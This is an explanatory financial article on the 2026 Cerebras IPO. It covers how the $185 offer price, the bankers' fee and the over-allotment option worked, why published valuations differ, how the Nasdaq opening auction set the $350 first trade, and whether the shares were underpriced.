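Banks that take inflated orders at face value can also give funds more shares than they wanted. The funds then sell the excess, which pushes the price down. In a well-known case, Facebook increased both the price and the number of shares shortly before its 2012 IPO, and many individuals received far more stock than they had expected. The stock closed just above its $38 offer price on the first day, with support from the underwriters, and fell to about $34 on the second.

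## The $185 price, the bankers' fee and the 4.5 million extra shares

### Negotiating the price

Cerebras negotiated the offer price on Wednesday 13 May with Morgan Stanley, Citigroup and Barclays, which represented all the underwriters. UBS was also a lead manager but not a representative.

The pricing factors Cerebras lists in the prospectus include the price-to-earnings and price-to-sales ratios of similar companies. These ratios were of little help, as with the first price range. Cerebras reported diluted earnings of $1.38 a share for 2025, or $0.42 after adjusting for the conversion of preferred stock and the stock awards that came with the IPO. The $185 price was therefore 134 times reported earnings and 440 times adjusted earnings, and Cerebras had those earnings only because of that year's accounting gain. Net tangible assets were $29.51 a share after the offering.

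Nicholas Smith, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, said the valuation "looked reasonable" at $185 when measured against 2028 forecasts, according to Reuters' *Cerebras shares skyrocket in debut as AI mania grips markets* (2026). He put enterprise value, which is a company's market value plus its debt and minus its cash, at 5.8 times that year's sales and 12.8 times its EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation).

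Together, the two multiples imply that Cerebras's 2028 EBITDA would be about 45% of its sales. They also imply 2028 sales of roughly $6 billion to $9 billion, depending on which shares Smith counted, which is 12 to 17 times the 2025 figure. The price was therefore reasonable only to someone who expected the OpenAI contract, and probably more contracts like it, to go well.

Each extra dollar on the price earned the banks another $705,000. With the same 30 million shares and the same percentage fee, Cerebras would have received:

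- $4.69 billion at $160, the top of the last range.
- $5.42 billion at $185.
- $5.86 billion at $200.

But a higher price also makes the stock more likely to fall below the offer price, which would leave new shareholders with a loss and make them warier of the company's next offering. A lower price reduces that risk, but the company may raise less money than it could have.

### What the banks committed to

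The same day, the underwriters signed a firm-commitment agreement. It required them to buy all 30 million shares if they bought any. In a best-efforts offering, by contrast, the banks sell what they can and the company bears the risk that some shares remain unsold. Best-efforts offerings are mostly for small companies that banks are unwilling to back with their own money.

Each bank was responsible only for the shares it had agreed to buy. Morgan Stanley had agreed to buy 9.8 million, for which it would pay Cerebras about $1.78 billion. If investors had backed out, the banks could have offered the remaining shares at a lower price, but they would still have owed Cerebras $180.6525 for each one.

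In practice the banks' risk was small, because they signed only after collecting the orders and delivered the shares two days later. The agreement also had conditions, such as requiring the banks' lawyers to approve certain legal matters. The main danger was a market shock between pricing and delivery that sharply cut the shares' value, since investors might then have refused to pay.

### The fee

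The underwriting discount of $4.3475 a share was 2.35% of the offer price, or $130.4 million on 30 million shares. Companies usually pay 7% in medium-sized US IPOs, which would have been $388.5 million here. Large companies can negotiate a lower percentage because the banks' work does not grow in proportion to deal size, and because banks compete hard for the best-known offerings.

Cerebras had apparently expected to pay a higher rate. In its 11 May filing, Cerebras (2026) estimated that selling the 4.5 million over-allotment shares at $155 each would bring in $674.5 million after the fee. The shares would have sold for $697.5 million, which implies a fee of about 3.3%. At that rate the banks would have earned about $183 million at the final price, $53 million more than they did. Cerebras does not explain the difference. The company may have negotiated a lower rate as the deal grew, or 3.3%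 may have been a cautious assumption.

The $2.6085 a share that the underwriters could pass on to other dealers is exactly 60% of the fee. This is the usual portion for placing shares with investors, and the rest pays for managing the offering and taking the risk. If the banks divided the whole fee in proportion to their commitments, Morgan Stanley received $42.8 million, Citigroup and Barclays $25.7 million each, and UBS $14.2 million. The actual split may differ, because banks often divide each part of the fee differently.

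The prospectus lists Credit Agricole's US securities business as an underwriter with no shares to buy. The firm acted as a financial adviser to Cerebras for a fee of up to 1.67% of what the underwriters earned, or at most $2.5 million, including the fee on the over-allotment shares.

### The right of first refusal

Cerebras also gave some of the underwriters a right of first refusal until September 2026. If the company raised more money by selling stock, these banks were entitled to lead roles in the sale.

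FINRA limits the total pay underwriters may receive from an offering, so it counts this right as part of that pay. It values the right at 1% of the proceeds, or $55.5 million on $5.55 billion, which brings the banks' pay to 3.35% by FINRA's measure. Cerebras did not pay the $55.5 million, which comes from a fixed formula rather than an estimate of what the right was worth to the banks.

The right was probably worth much less. Cerebras had agreed to a lock-up that barred it from selling new shares to raise cash for 180 days or until after its third-quarter results, whichever came sooner. The third quarter ends on 30 September, so the right was due to expire before the lock-up did. Cerebras could have sold such shares before the right expired only with the banks' consent. Such a right is worth more when it outlasts the lock-up, because the company then cannot freely choose other banks for its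 next offering.

Nine of the 14 underwriters, or their affiliates, were also lenders under a credit facility that Cerebras arranged in April. Banks commonly win a role in an IPO by lending to the company beforehand. Lending also gives them a reason to want the IPO to raise plenty of cash, since that makes their loans safer.

### What was left for Cerebras

Cerebras raised $5.4085 billion from the 30 million shares after deducting the banks' fee and about $11.1 million for lawyers, auditors, registration and other costs.

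Cerebras also used this money to pay the $416.1 million in employees' taxes. About 4.8 million shares of stock awards vested with the IPO, and employees owed income tax on them. Cerebras held back 2.25 million of these shares and paid the tax in cash. In effect, it bought the shares from its employees at $185 each, while receiving $180.65 for each share it sold to the public. The company was left with $4.99 billion.

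Cerebras could instead have kept the $416.1 million by letting employees sell shares in the market to pay the tax, as it planned to do for awards vesting in June and August. But employees would have had to sell more than two million shares soon after the IPO, which could have pushed the price down, and existing shareholders would have owned a slightly smaller percentage of the company. Paying in cash also made the tax bill depend on the offer price. On 11 May, Cerebras had estimated the bill at $329.6 million, assuming a price of $155 a share.

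### Why published valuations differ

News reports valued Cerebras very differently at the same share price because they counted different numbers of shares. Futuriom's *Cerebras Shares Soar in Chip IPO* (2026) put it at about $40 billion, while Reuters reported $56.43 billion.

Futuriom's figure matches the 215.1 million shares outstanding after the offering. Bloomberg also used shares outstanding for its $34.4 billion valuation at $160 a share. The Reuters figure is a fully diluted valuation, and dividing it by $185 gives 305 million shares. Its $106.75 billion valuation at the opening price of $350 also gives exactly 305 million. The Information's $56 billion figure includes all outstanding options, grants and warrants.

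The prospectus contains the numbers needed to rebuild this larger count:

- 215.1 million shares outstanding after the offering.
- 28.4 million shares from stock options, which their holders can buy for an average of $4.97 each.
- 15.7 million shares from stock awards that depend on employees staying at the company.
- 9.0 million shares from awards to founders that depend on market-based targets.
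- 33.4 million shares from OpenAI's warrant.
- 2.7 million shares from the warrant for Amazon's cloud division, at $100 each.

These add up to 304.3 million shares, 0.7 million short of the 305 million. The difference is worth about $128 million at $185 a share and may come from rounding. The count excludes 46.2 million shares that Cerebras reserved for future employee awards and share purchases, because nobody had a claim to them yet.

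Analysts can also count shares differently. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems sets terms for $3.4 billion IPO* (2026) gave a fully diluted value of $35.7 billion at $120 a share, which implies 297.5 million shares. That is 7.5 million fewer than 305 million, and 2 million of the difference comes from the offering, which was still 28 million shares at that point.

The table uses 2025 revenue of $510.0 million and both share counts. Neither count includes the over-allotment shares, which add $0.8 billion at the offer price.

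| Price per share | Value of 215.1 million shares outstanding | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Value of 305 million shares, fully diluted | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $185, offer price | $39.8 billion | 78 | $56.4 billion | 111 |
| $311.07, first close | $66.9 billion | 131 | $94.9 billion | 186 |
| $350, opening price | $75.3 billion | 148 | $106.8 billion | 209 |

Converge Digest reported fully diluted estimates of $95 billion to $106 billion after the first day and attributed the range to different methods and share counts. But the same 305 million shares give both ends of the range, one at the closing price and the other at the opening price.

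#### Which count to use

The value of the shares outstanding understates what the whole company costs because it excludes unissued shares that people already have a claim to. Most of the stock options, for example, were certain to be worth exercising at any price near $185.

The fully diluted value has the opposite problem because it treats every potential share as if it already existed and cost nothing. Ignoring the cost makes little difference for the options and Amazon's warrant, whose holders would pay Cerebras about $411 million in total. OpenAI's warrant matters much more. At $185 each, the warrant's shares were worth $6.2 billion, and OpenAI could buy all of them for $334.

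OpenAI had earned only 4.5 million of these shares by the IPO, in return for lending Cerebras about $1 billion in January. Another 5.6 million depended on Cerebras's market value or on certain payments from OpenAI. The remaining 23.4 million depended on deliveries of computing capacity. Counting only the shares already earned lowers the fully diluted valuation from $56.4 billion to $51.1 billion.

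This also makes the multiple of 111 times revenue misleading. The valuation counts shares that OpenAI receives only if it buys far more computing capacity, but the revenue figure includes none of those purchases. An investor who counts all of OpenAI's shares should compare the valuation with a revenue forecast that includes OpenAI's spending.

The prospectus's count of outstanding shares was slightly out of date. It starts from the shares that existed on 31 December 2025 and adjusts for some later changes, but leaves out 3.7 million Class N shares issued between January and April. Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), its first quarterly report as a public company, shows that a single investor bought 1.9 million of them in January for a cent each by exercising a warrant, and that G42 acquired 1.7 million in April on the same terms. Cerebras sold the other 0.2 million in March for $89.0156 each.

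By 17 June Cerebras had 226.5 million shares outstanding, including the over-allotment shares and others issued to employees. At the offer price they would have been worth $41.9 billion. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $193.4 million, up from $99.5 million a year earlier. At $185 each, the 215.1 million shares were worth 78 times revenue for 2025 and 66 times revenue for the latest four quarters.

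### How the over-allotment option works

The over-allotment option lets the banks sell more shares than they have agreed to buy, without taking a large risk if the price rises. It is nicknamed the greenshoe after the Green Shoe Manufacturing Company, an early user of such an option in the 1960s. FINRA limits the option to 15% of the offering. Cerebras set it at the full 15% from the start, when the offering was 28 million shares and the option covered another 4.2 million.

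The option works in four steps:

1. At pricing, the banks allocate 34.5 million shares to investors at $185 each. They are bound to buy only 30 million from Cerebras.

2. The banks now owe investors 4.5 million shares that they do not have. This is a short position, since they have sold something they must still obtain. They have sold the extra shares for $832.5 million.

3. The stock starts trading, and the banks watch the price. They have 30 days from the date of the prospectus, until 12 June, to decide where to get the 4.5 million shares. If they have to deliver before deciding, they usually borrow shares from an existing holder.

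4. The banks either buy the shares in the market or use the option to buy them from Cerebras at $180.6525, the offer price less the fee. They can also combine the two.

The banks switch from one choice to the other at $180.65, not $185. Between these two prices, buying shares in the market costs less than investors paid but more than using the option.

#### If the stock falls to $170

At a market price of $170, the banks buy the 4.5 million shares in the market for $765.0 million. They sold these shares for $832.5 million, so they gain $67.5 million before any payments to other dealers. Using the option would have earned them only the ordinary $19.6 million fee on the extra shares.

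The bankers' purchases support the price by giving investors who want to sell a buyer for up to 4.5 million shares, 15% of the original offering, when few others may want to buy. Cerebras then sells only its 30 million shares and raises no extra money.

The support is limited because the banks have no short position left to cover once they have bought back 4.5 million shares. They can buy more to stabilise the price, but would then own shares that might lose value. US rules also bar stabilising bids above the offer price. Cerebras warned in the prospectus that such purchases could keep the price higher than it would otherwise be, and that the banks could stop them at any time.

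The banks can also earn more if the shares fall modestly than if they rise, which gives them some reason to accept a high offer price. But a bank whose IPOs regularly fall will find it harder to sell the next one, and heavy buying by the bank pushes up the price it has to pay.

#### If the stock rises to $311.07

Buying 4.5 million shares in the market at the first day's closing price would have cost the banks $1.40 billion. They had sold the shares for $832.5 million, so they would have lost $567.3 million. Instead, they used the option to buy the shares from Cerebras for $812.9 million and kept the difference of $19.6 million as their fee.

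The banks had already sold the extra shares at $185 before trading began, so they could not buy them at $180.65 and sell them at $311.07. Cerebras also allowed them to use the option only to cover over-allotments, not to buy shares from the company and sell them at the market price.

The $567.3 million gain went to the investors who received the extra shares. The banks allocated all 34.5 million shares together, and no investor could tell whether a particular share was one of the original 30 million or one of the extra 4.5 million.

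#### Naked short positions

The banks can also sell more shares than the option covers. The excess is called a naked short position, and the banks can close it only by buying shares in the market.

If the banks had allocated 35.5 million Cerebras shares, they would have been short 5.5 million, with the option covering 4.5 million and the other one million naked. At $170, the naked short would have earned them another $15 million and let them buy one million more shares to support the price. At $311.07, it would have lost them $126.1 million, or 84% of their fee for the whole IPO.

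Banks therefore take naked short positions mainly when they expect the stock to be weak. Cerebras's banks had little reason to, given the reported demand. No public document shows whether they did, because the company's figures cover only the shares it sold.

### Why a company grants the option

The option would give investors some support if the stock fell and raise more money for Cerebras if the stock rose. But Cerebras would then have to sell the extra shares at $180.65 each when investors were willing to pay more.

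A company can limit this cost with a smaller option, but the banks can then safely oversell fewer shares and have less to buy back if the price falls. Existing shareholders can instead provide the extra shares. This avoids dilution, but the shareholders receive the money instead of the company, and they give up any gain above the offer price. Without an option, banks that want to support the stock must either take a naked short position or buy shares for their own account.

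Cerebras could have included all 34.5 million shares in the original offering if it had been certain it could sell them at $185. It would have received the same amount, but unless it granted a further option, the banks would have had no covered short position with which to support the price.

### Full exercise on 15 May

The underwriters needed only two of their 30 days: Cerebras announced on 15 May that they had used the option in full.

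If the banks had waited, they could have bought the shares more cheaply only if the stock fell below $180.65, a drop of 42% from the first close within four weeks. In the meantime they would have needed to borrow 4.5 million shares to deliver to investors, when few holders were free to lend them, and Cerebras would have had to wait for its money.

| | 30 million shares | Extra 4.5 million shares | Total |
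|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by investors | $5,550.0 million | $832.5 million | $6,382.5 million |
| Banks' fee | $130.4 million | $19.6 million | $150.0 million |
| Received by Cerebras before other costs | $5,419.6 million | $812.9 million | $6,232.5 million |

The extra shares raised the new investors' stake in the company from 13.9% to 15.7%, based on the share count in the prospectus. Cerebras had estimated its costs other than the bankers' fee at about $11.1 million, which would have left proceeds of $6,221.4 million. In its June report, Cerebras gave a combined figure of $165.1 million for the fee and other costs, which implies other costs of about $15.1 million and final proceeds of $6,217.4 million, before employees' taxes.

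## The first trade at $350 and the first day on Nasdaq

### How Nasdaq opens a new stock

By the evening of 13 May the banks had sold 34.5 million shares, but the buyers could not resell them until Nasdaq had set an opening price. Nasdaq sets that price in an auction called the IPO Halt Cross. It collects orders for several hours without executing any, then chooses one price and completes all the matching trades at that price.

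The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2017) gives the steps, with all times in New York:

1. From 4 a.m., brokers can enter and cancel orders for the auction.

2. As the scheduled opening approaches, Nasdaq starts to publish an indicative price, which is the price the auction would produce if it took place at that moment. This period lasts ten minutes, and brokers can keep entering orders.

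3. A waiting period of no fixed length follows. Nasdaq keeps updating the indicative price until the underwriter reports that the stock is ready to trade.

4. Nasdaq shows the underwriter the price it expects. If the underwriter approves, Nasdaq makes two checks. The auction must fill every market order, meaning an order with no price limit, and the final price must fall within a band around the expected price that the underwriter chose beforehand. If either check fails, the waiting period continues.

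5. Nasdaq runs the auction, and ordinary trading begins.

Suppose the expected price is $350 and the underwriter has chosen a band of $5. If a large order arrives at the last moment and moves the price to $360, the stock does not open.

Nasdaq chooses the opening price at which the most shares change hands. If several prices tie, it takes the one that leaves the fewest shares unmatched. The $185 offer price matters only as a later tie-breaker, so the procedure doesn't keep the opening price close to it.

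FINRA bars brokers from accepting market orders to buy a newly issued stock before trading begins. A customer who wants to buy in the auction must therefore name a maximum price. Without this rule, someone who had read that Cerebras was selling at $185 could have placed a market order overnight and unexpectedly paid $350.

### How an auction can reach $350

The orders in this example are invented. Six buyers want a total of 2,500 shares:

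- 300 shares at up to $450
- 200 shares at up to $400
- 200 shares at up to $350
- 300 shares at up to $300
- 500 shares at up to $250
- 1,000 shares at up to $200

Five holders offer 1,300 shares:

- 100 shares at any price
- 200 shares at $250 or more
- 200 shares at $300 or more
- 200 shares at $350 or more
- 600 shares at $400 or more

At each possible price, Nasdaq adds up the shares buyers would take and, separately, the shares holders would sell. The smaller total is how many shares can trade at that price.

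| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares holders would sell | Shares that trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 2,500 | 100 | 100 |
| $250 | 1,500 | 300 | 300 |
| $300 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| **$350** | **700** | **700** | **700** |
| $400 | 500 | 1,300 | 500 |

The stock opens at $350. Everyone who trades at the open gets that price, including the buyer who would have paid $450 and the holder who would have sold at any price.

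The stock would still open at $350 if the largest order, for 1,000 shares at $200, were ten times as large. But if one more holder offers 500 shares at any price, the opening price falls to $300, because that becomes the price at which the most shares trade.

The main difference between the auction and the sale the night before was how many shares needed buyers. The banks had to sell all 34.5 million at a single price, while the Nasdaq auction only needed buyers for the shares that investors offered for sale. If most IPO investors kept their shares, a fairly small group of eager buyers could set the price.

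*IPO Price Discovery* (2024), a study of 824 Nasdaq IPOs between 2010 and 2020, found that a significant proportion of the heavy first-day trading took place in the opening auction. If Cerebras followed this pattern, many of the people who bought on 14 May paid exactly $350.

### Deciding when to open

The underwriter decides when trading opens but cannot simply choose the price. According to the Federal Register, the underwriter usually waits until most of the expected orders have arrived and the price and quantity look stable.

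Delaying the first trade can bring in more sellers. A fund that planned to keep its shares may change its mind when it sees an indicative price of $350, and the bank can call clients who received shares and ask if they want to sell. But a rising indicative price can also attract buyers who fear missing out. IPO investors cannot sell on the exchange during the delay, and the wider market may fall before trading starts. Opening quickly avoids these problems, but with few sell orders in the auction, the price may be far too high and drop soon afterwards.

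A company can also list on the New York Stock Exchange, where a trading firm responsible for the stock, called the designated market maker, plays a central part in the opening. The firm can use its own money to fill a gap between buy and sell orders. This may make the opening steadier, but it also makes it more dependent on one firm's judgment.

The auction can fail. When Facebook went public on Nasdaq in 2012, investors cancelled orders while the exchange's system was calculating the opening price, forcing it to restart repeatedly. The stock opened about half an hour late, and more than 30,000 orders were stuck for over two hours. Nasdaq paid a $10 million penalty to settle the SEC's charges.

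### The day's trading

| 14 May, New York time | Price | Compared with $185 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the opening, indicated | about $351 | +90% |
| First trade | $350 | +89% |
| By 1:26 p.m. | above $370 | more than +100% |
| High, reached by 2:17 p.m. | $386.34 | +109% |
| At 2:17 p.m. | about $300 | +62% |
| Mid-afternoon | $328 | +77% |
| Close, 4 p.m. | $311.07 | +68% |

*Chipmaker Cerebras indicated to open about 90% higher in U.S. market debut* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) gave an indicated price almost identical to that of the first trade. Shetti, Wang and Cherney (2026) reported for Reuters that the first trade was at $350.

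Nasdaq does not open new stocks before 10 a.m., and *Cerebras IPO Blew Past Every Estimate* (Gill, 2026) puts the first Cerebras trade in the morning. *Cerebras CEO says AI chip demand is ‘not speculative’* (Nolan and Goldman, 2026) reports that the shares had more than doubled by 1:26 p.m. It says they did so when trading opened, but the price had to reach $370 to double, and it did that only after the first trade at $350.

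#### The high

The day's high was $386.34, the figure given by two market-data services, YCharts' *Cerebras Systems, Inc. (CBRS)* (2026) and Stock Analysis' *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS)* (2026). It also fits the $386 that Gill reported during the session. Other reports put the high at $385 or $385.85.

The other two highs, about $385.85 in Parameter (2026) and $385 in Axios, are probably too low. Either source may have missed the highest trade, for example because its price feed covered only some exchanges. Axios may also have dropped the cents.

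#### The volatility halt

Nasdaq stopped trading in Cerebras at one point because the price was moving too fast, Bloomberg reported. US exchanges do this under a rule called limit up-limit down, which sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For a newly listed stock at this price, the band is 10% in each direction. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes, then restarts with another auction.

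Right after an opening, the rule uses the opening price instead of an average. The first band for Cerebras was therefore $315 to $385, and the stock could not reach its high of $386.34 until the average had risen a little. The climb to that high and the later drop towards $300 were each large enough to cause a halt if they happened within a few minutes.

A halt gives investors time to enter orders that counter a sudden price move. It also prevents holders from selling when they may most want to. Some traders rush to sell before the price reaches the limit, which can make the move worse.

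#### The close and the volume

The closing price of $311.07 also came from an auction. According to Nasdaq's guide to these auctions, the exchange combines orders placed specifically for the close with those already waiting in ordinary trading and sets a single price for all of them.

By then the stock had fallen by a fifth from its high. Nicholas Smith, the Renaissance Capital analyst who had found the valuation reasonable at $185, told Shetti and colleagues that the valuation at the price after trading opened was "quite high even out to 2028."

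Investors traded 33.5 million shares during the day, according to YCharts, almost as many as the banks had sold. The stock never traded below $300, so these trades were worth at least $10 billion, well above the $6.38 billion IPO investors paid. Cathie Wood's fund company, ARK, bought Cerebras shares while trimming its holdings in the chipmakers TSMC and AMD, according to Stocktwits' *CBRS Stock Surges 68% On Nasdaq Debut*.

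### Who had made money by the close

An investor's result at the close depended on when they had bought.

| Buyer | Price paid | Gain or loss at $311.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Investor with an allocation | $185 | +68% |
| Buyer at the day's low | $300 | +4% |
| Buyer in the opening auction | $350 | −11% |
| Buyer at the day's high | $386.34 | −19% |

At the close, an investor who had been allotted 100 shares for $18,500 had a paper gain of $12,607, while one who had bought 100 shares in the opening auction for $35,000 had a paper loss of $3,893. A buyer at the day's lowest price was only 4% ahead.

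Investors with an allocation did better by selling early than by holding. Those who sold in the opening auction made 89%, and a sale at the high would have made 109%. Few can have sold at exactly the high, but anyone with an allocation could enter a sell order for the auction.

### How many shares could trade

At most 37 million shares were available on the first day:

- 30 million from the original offering.
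- 4.5 million over-allotment shares.
- Up to 2.5 million held by employees other than directors and senior officers.

This was about 17% of the company's shares, including the over-allotment. Cerebras released the employees' 2.5 million shares at 6 a.m., several hours before the opening, so employees could offer them in the auction. Selling all of them at $350 would have brought in $875 million.

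The number of shares for sale was probably much smaller, because many funds buy in an IPO to hold. If IPO investors had kept 70% of their shares and employees had sold everything they could, fewer than 13 million shares would have come onto the market. At the day's volume, each of those shares would have changed hands 2.6 times on average.

Investors who thought $350 was too high but owned no shares could try to sell borrowed shares short, but most existing holders were locked up and could not easily lend theirs. A small float can therefore keep the price from reflecting pessimistic views for a while.

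Companies usually bar employees from selling for the full lock-up period. An early release lets employees turn some of their pay into cash and gives the market more shares when demand is highest. But heavy selling by employees can look like a lack of confidence, and outside shareholders who are still locked up may resent the difference. Cerebras chose a small release that added 7% to the supply of shares from the IPO.

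### The shares released on the second day

Employees could sell up to another 2.5 million shares from 6 a.m. on 15 May if the first closing price was more than 133% of the offer price, or $246.05. The stock closed $65 above that threshold.

Axios wrongly reported that around 30 million more shares would become available that day, some of them held by directors and officers. Under the schedule in the prospectus, directors, officers and outside shareholders could not sell until the second trading day after Cerebras published its first-quarter earnings, when up to about 27.7 million shares were due for release. Adding the 2.5 million employee shares gives 30.2 million, so Axios seems to have combined the two releases and given both the earlier date.

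The error greatly overstates the supply of tradable shares. An extra 30 million shares would have increased the number that could trade by 81%, from 37 million to 67 million. The actual release raised it to at most 39.5 million, an increase of 7%.

If the stock had closed at or below $246.05, the same employee shares would have been included in the release after first-quarter earnings, so the trigger affected only how soon employees could sell them.

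This type of price trigger adds shares when demand is strong and holds them back when the stock is weak. Cerebras based it on the closing price, so a brief jump during the day would not release shares. The release was the same size for any close above the threshold, so a close at $247 would have freed as many shares as the actual close at $311.07, even though the higher price suggested a much greater shortage of shares.

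### The bets placed before the opening

Before Cerebras listed, traders were already betting on its stock through perpetual contracts on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. These contracts are bets on a price and have no end date. Buyers and sellers both put up collateral, and neither needs to own any shares. Buyers gain when the contract's price rises, and sellers gain when it falls. For a listed stock, regular payments between the two sides keep the contract's price close to the share price. Before a listing there is no share price, so the contract's price depends on what traders are willing to bet.

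A few hours before trading began, Arthur Hayes, the investment chief of the crypto firm Maelstrom, looked at the Cerebras contract to estimate the opening price. The contract implied a price of about $277, 50% above the offer price, Gill reports. The stock opened at $350, 26% above that estimate, and closed its first day 12% above it.

Trade.xyz runs its markets on Hyperliquid, so this was probably the same Cerebras contract that had stood at $280 to $300 there the week before.

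Such a market can show before the opening that people with money at stake expect a large rise. It was right about that for Cerebras. It also lets pessimists bet against a stock before they can borrow any shares. But there are several reasons not to read $277 as a forecast of the first trade:

- The contract had no end date, so traders may have been betting on the price days or weeks later.
- They could not know how many shares IPO investors would offer in the auction, and the opening price depends heavily on this.
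- Investors who expected to receive shares at $185 could bet against the contract to secure part of their profit. This would have pushed its price down, whatever they thought the stock would do.
- The market was small. Twelve days of trading in the Trade.xyz contract came to less than 1% of the value of the Cerebras shares traded on the first day.

Traders who noticed that the contract was too cheap also had no simple way to correct its price. When a stock is listed, traders can buy whichever is cheaper, the contract or the share, and sell the other, which brings the two prices together. They couldn't do this before Cerebras shares began trading.

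Nasdaq's indicative price was far more accurate because it came from the orders waiting for the auction. But it became available only shortly before the opening, after the company had sold its shares.

Gill concludes that the crypto traders underestimated demand from institutions. The opening price alone cannot show this, because individuals and institutions bid in the same auction. A shortage of sellers would also have raised the price.

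### The fall on 15 May

The stock opened on Friday at $298.49, 4% below Thursday's close. It rose no higher than $306.78 and closed at $279.72, down $31.35, or 10%, for the day, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2026). About 17 million shares traded, half as many as on Thursday.

About 40% of the fall had happened by the opening. The newly released employee shares may have contributed, but even if employees sold all 2.5 million, that would be only about 15% of the day's volume. Most of the selling must have come from others, such as IPO investors taking profits and Thursday's buyers limiting their losses. The release could still have had a disproportionate effect, because a small amount of extra supply can move a price when few buyers are left near the last trade.

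Friday's close was within 1% of the $277 price on Hyperliquid before the opening. This is only one stock, so the match could easily be chance.

At Friday's close, investors who had received an IPO allocation were still up 51%. Buyers in Thursday's opening auction had lost 20%, and anyone who bought at Thursday's high had lost 28%. No shares traded below $300 in Thursday's session, so everyone who bought then and still held at the close on Friday had lost at least 6.7%.

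## Was $185 too low?

### The money left on the table

Cerebras sold its shares for $185 each, and a day later they closed at $311.07, which was $126.07 higher. The money left on the table was $3.78 billion on the original 30 million shares, or $4.35 billion including the 4.5 million over-allotment shares. Either figure is 29 times what the banks earned on the same shares.

Companies bargain hard over the banks' fee because it is a visible cost, while a low offer price never appears as a cost in the accounts. Cerebras paid the banks about $53 million less than it would have at the fee rate it had assumed on 11 May. Raising the offer price by $1.81 would have brought in the same amount.

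Jay Ritter, a University of Florida finance professor who keeps widely used statistics on US IPOs, describes money left on the table as a transfer of wealth from the company's shareholders to the investors who got shares at the offer price (*Money Left on the Table in IPOs by Firm*, 2025). Cerebras's existing shareholders lost this wealth through dilution. At $311.07 a share, the company could have raised the same $5.55 billion by selling 17.8 million shares instead of 30 million, and the new investors would have owned 8.8% of the company instead of 13.9%.

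Even 17.8 million is slightly too high, because raising the same cash with fewer shares makes each share worth more. Ritter (2019), in *Why Don’t Issuers Get Upset About Leaving Money on the Table*, allows for this by holding the amount raised and the company's total market value fixed. On Cerebras's figures, ignoring fees, the calculation goes like this:

1. At the first close, the 215.1 million shares were worth $66.9 billion, including the $5.55 billion of new cash.
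2. Without that cash, the company was worth $61.4 billion, or $331.50 for each of the 185.1 million existing shares.
3. At $331.50, Cerebras would have had to sell only 16.7 million shares to raise $5.55 billion.
4. The existing shares were actually worth $57.6 billion at the close. The difference from $61.4 billion is the same $3.78 billion, or $20.43 for each existing share.

Benchmark, a venture capital firm and early investor, held about 8.1% of Cerebras after the IPO, according to Bloomberg Government's *Benchmark, Eclipse Reap Billions in Returns From Cerebras IPO* (2026). Its share of the $3.78 billion was therefore about $306 million, more than the $268 million it had invested in the company.

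### Could Cerebras have sold 30 million shares at $311?

These figures are all calculated as if Cerebras could have sold the whole offering at the closing price, and nobody knows whether it could. That price came from trading in a small float, while the banks had to place the whole offering at once.

The table shows how much more Cerebras could have raised at several possible values of the "highest price", which is the most it could have charged per share and still sold all 30 million shares.

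| Highest price for all 30 million shares | Money left on the table | Shares needed to raise $5.55 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.45 billion | 27.8 million |
| $225 | $1.20 billion | 24.7 million |
| $250 | $1.95 billion | 22.2 million |
| $279.72, the second day's close | $2.84 billion | 19.8 million |
| $311.07, the first day's close | $3.78 billion | 17.8 million |

Airbnb's IPO in December 2020 raised the same problem. Airbnb sold 51.5 million shares, 70.4 million traded on the first day, and the price more than doubled. Pressman (2020) blamed the jump on too many investors seeking too few shares and suggested larger offerings. If that is right, part of a first-day jump comes from scarcity, and a company that sells more shares will have a lower first-day closing price.

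Defenders of the usual calculation can point out that IPO investors were free to sell. By the close, everyone who owned a tradable share had chosen to keep it rather than sell it for about $311. On this view, the entire offering had willing holders at that price.

But some of those holders had other reasons to wait, such as protecting their allocations in later IPOs, and pessimists could hardly sell the stock short. The jump also attracted buyers. A fund willing to hold at $311 after watching the stock open at $350 might have refused to pay $311 the night before trading began.

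A stock can also be below its first-day close years later. Snowflake, a data software company, closed its first day in September 2020 at $253.93, and investors who bought at that price were still losing money in May 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *Cerebras stock faces 10% drop reality check after massive IPO debut*.

Cerebras could probably have charged more than $185. Its chief executive said orders were 25 times the offering, and after two days of trading the stock was 51% above the offer price. At $200, Cerebras would have raised another $450 million before fees, and the offer price would still have been 36% below the first close. At $300, the banks would have been relying on demand from people who had not placed orders with them.

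### How Cerebras compares with other IPOs

Most IPOs rise on their first day. Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings: Underpricing* (2026) covers 9,343 US IPOs from 1980 to 2025 and reports an average first-day return of 19.0%. A few very large jumps pull up that average, and the median was 7.0%. On their first day, 16.5% of the stocks closed below their offer price.

Since 1980, companies that priced their IPOs above their first range have risen an average of 50% on their first day of trading, compared with 12% for those that priced within the range and 3% for those that priced below it. In 1999 and 2000, at the height of the dot-com boom, the average for IPOs priced above their range was 122%.

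The next table shows what the IPO price would have been if Cerebras's first-day return had matched an average from Ritter's data and the stock had still closed at $311.07. Extra proceeds are for 30 million shares, before the fee.

| Comparison group | Average first-day return | Implied Cerebras offer price | Extra proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IPOs, 1980–2025 | 19.0% | $261 | $2.29 billion |
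| All IPOs in 2025 | 29.3% | $241 | $1.67 billion |
| Technology IPOs, 1980–2025 | 31.2% | $237 | $1.56 billion |
| IPOs priced above their range, 2020–2025 | 51% | $206 | $0.63 billion |

The last row is the closest match, and by that comparison the Cerebras price looks only somewhat low. Cerebras was also an extreme case within that group, since it priced 48% above the top of its first range. But the comparison doesn't show whether banks price all such companies too low. If they do, the Cerebras price was too low even though it was close to the norm.

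#### The largest sums

Large offerings look worse in dollar amounts than in percentages. The table includes the four largest sums in Ritter's 2025 list by company, along with three more recent IPOs. Figma's figures come from Olshan's *The Wall Street Journal Takes a Look at First Day Stock Pops*, a law firm's summary of the newspaper's reporting. SpaceX's come from Tully's *The $17 billion mistake hidden inside SpaceX’s blockbuster IPO* (2026). All the sums exclude over-allotment shares.

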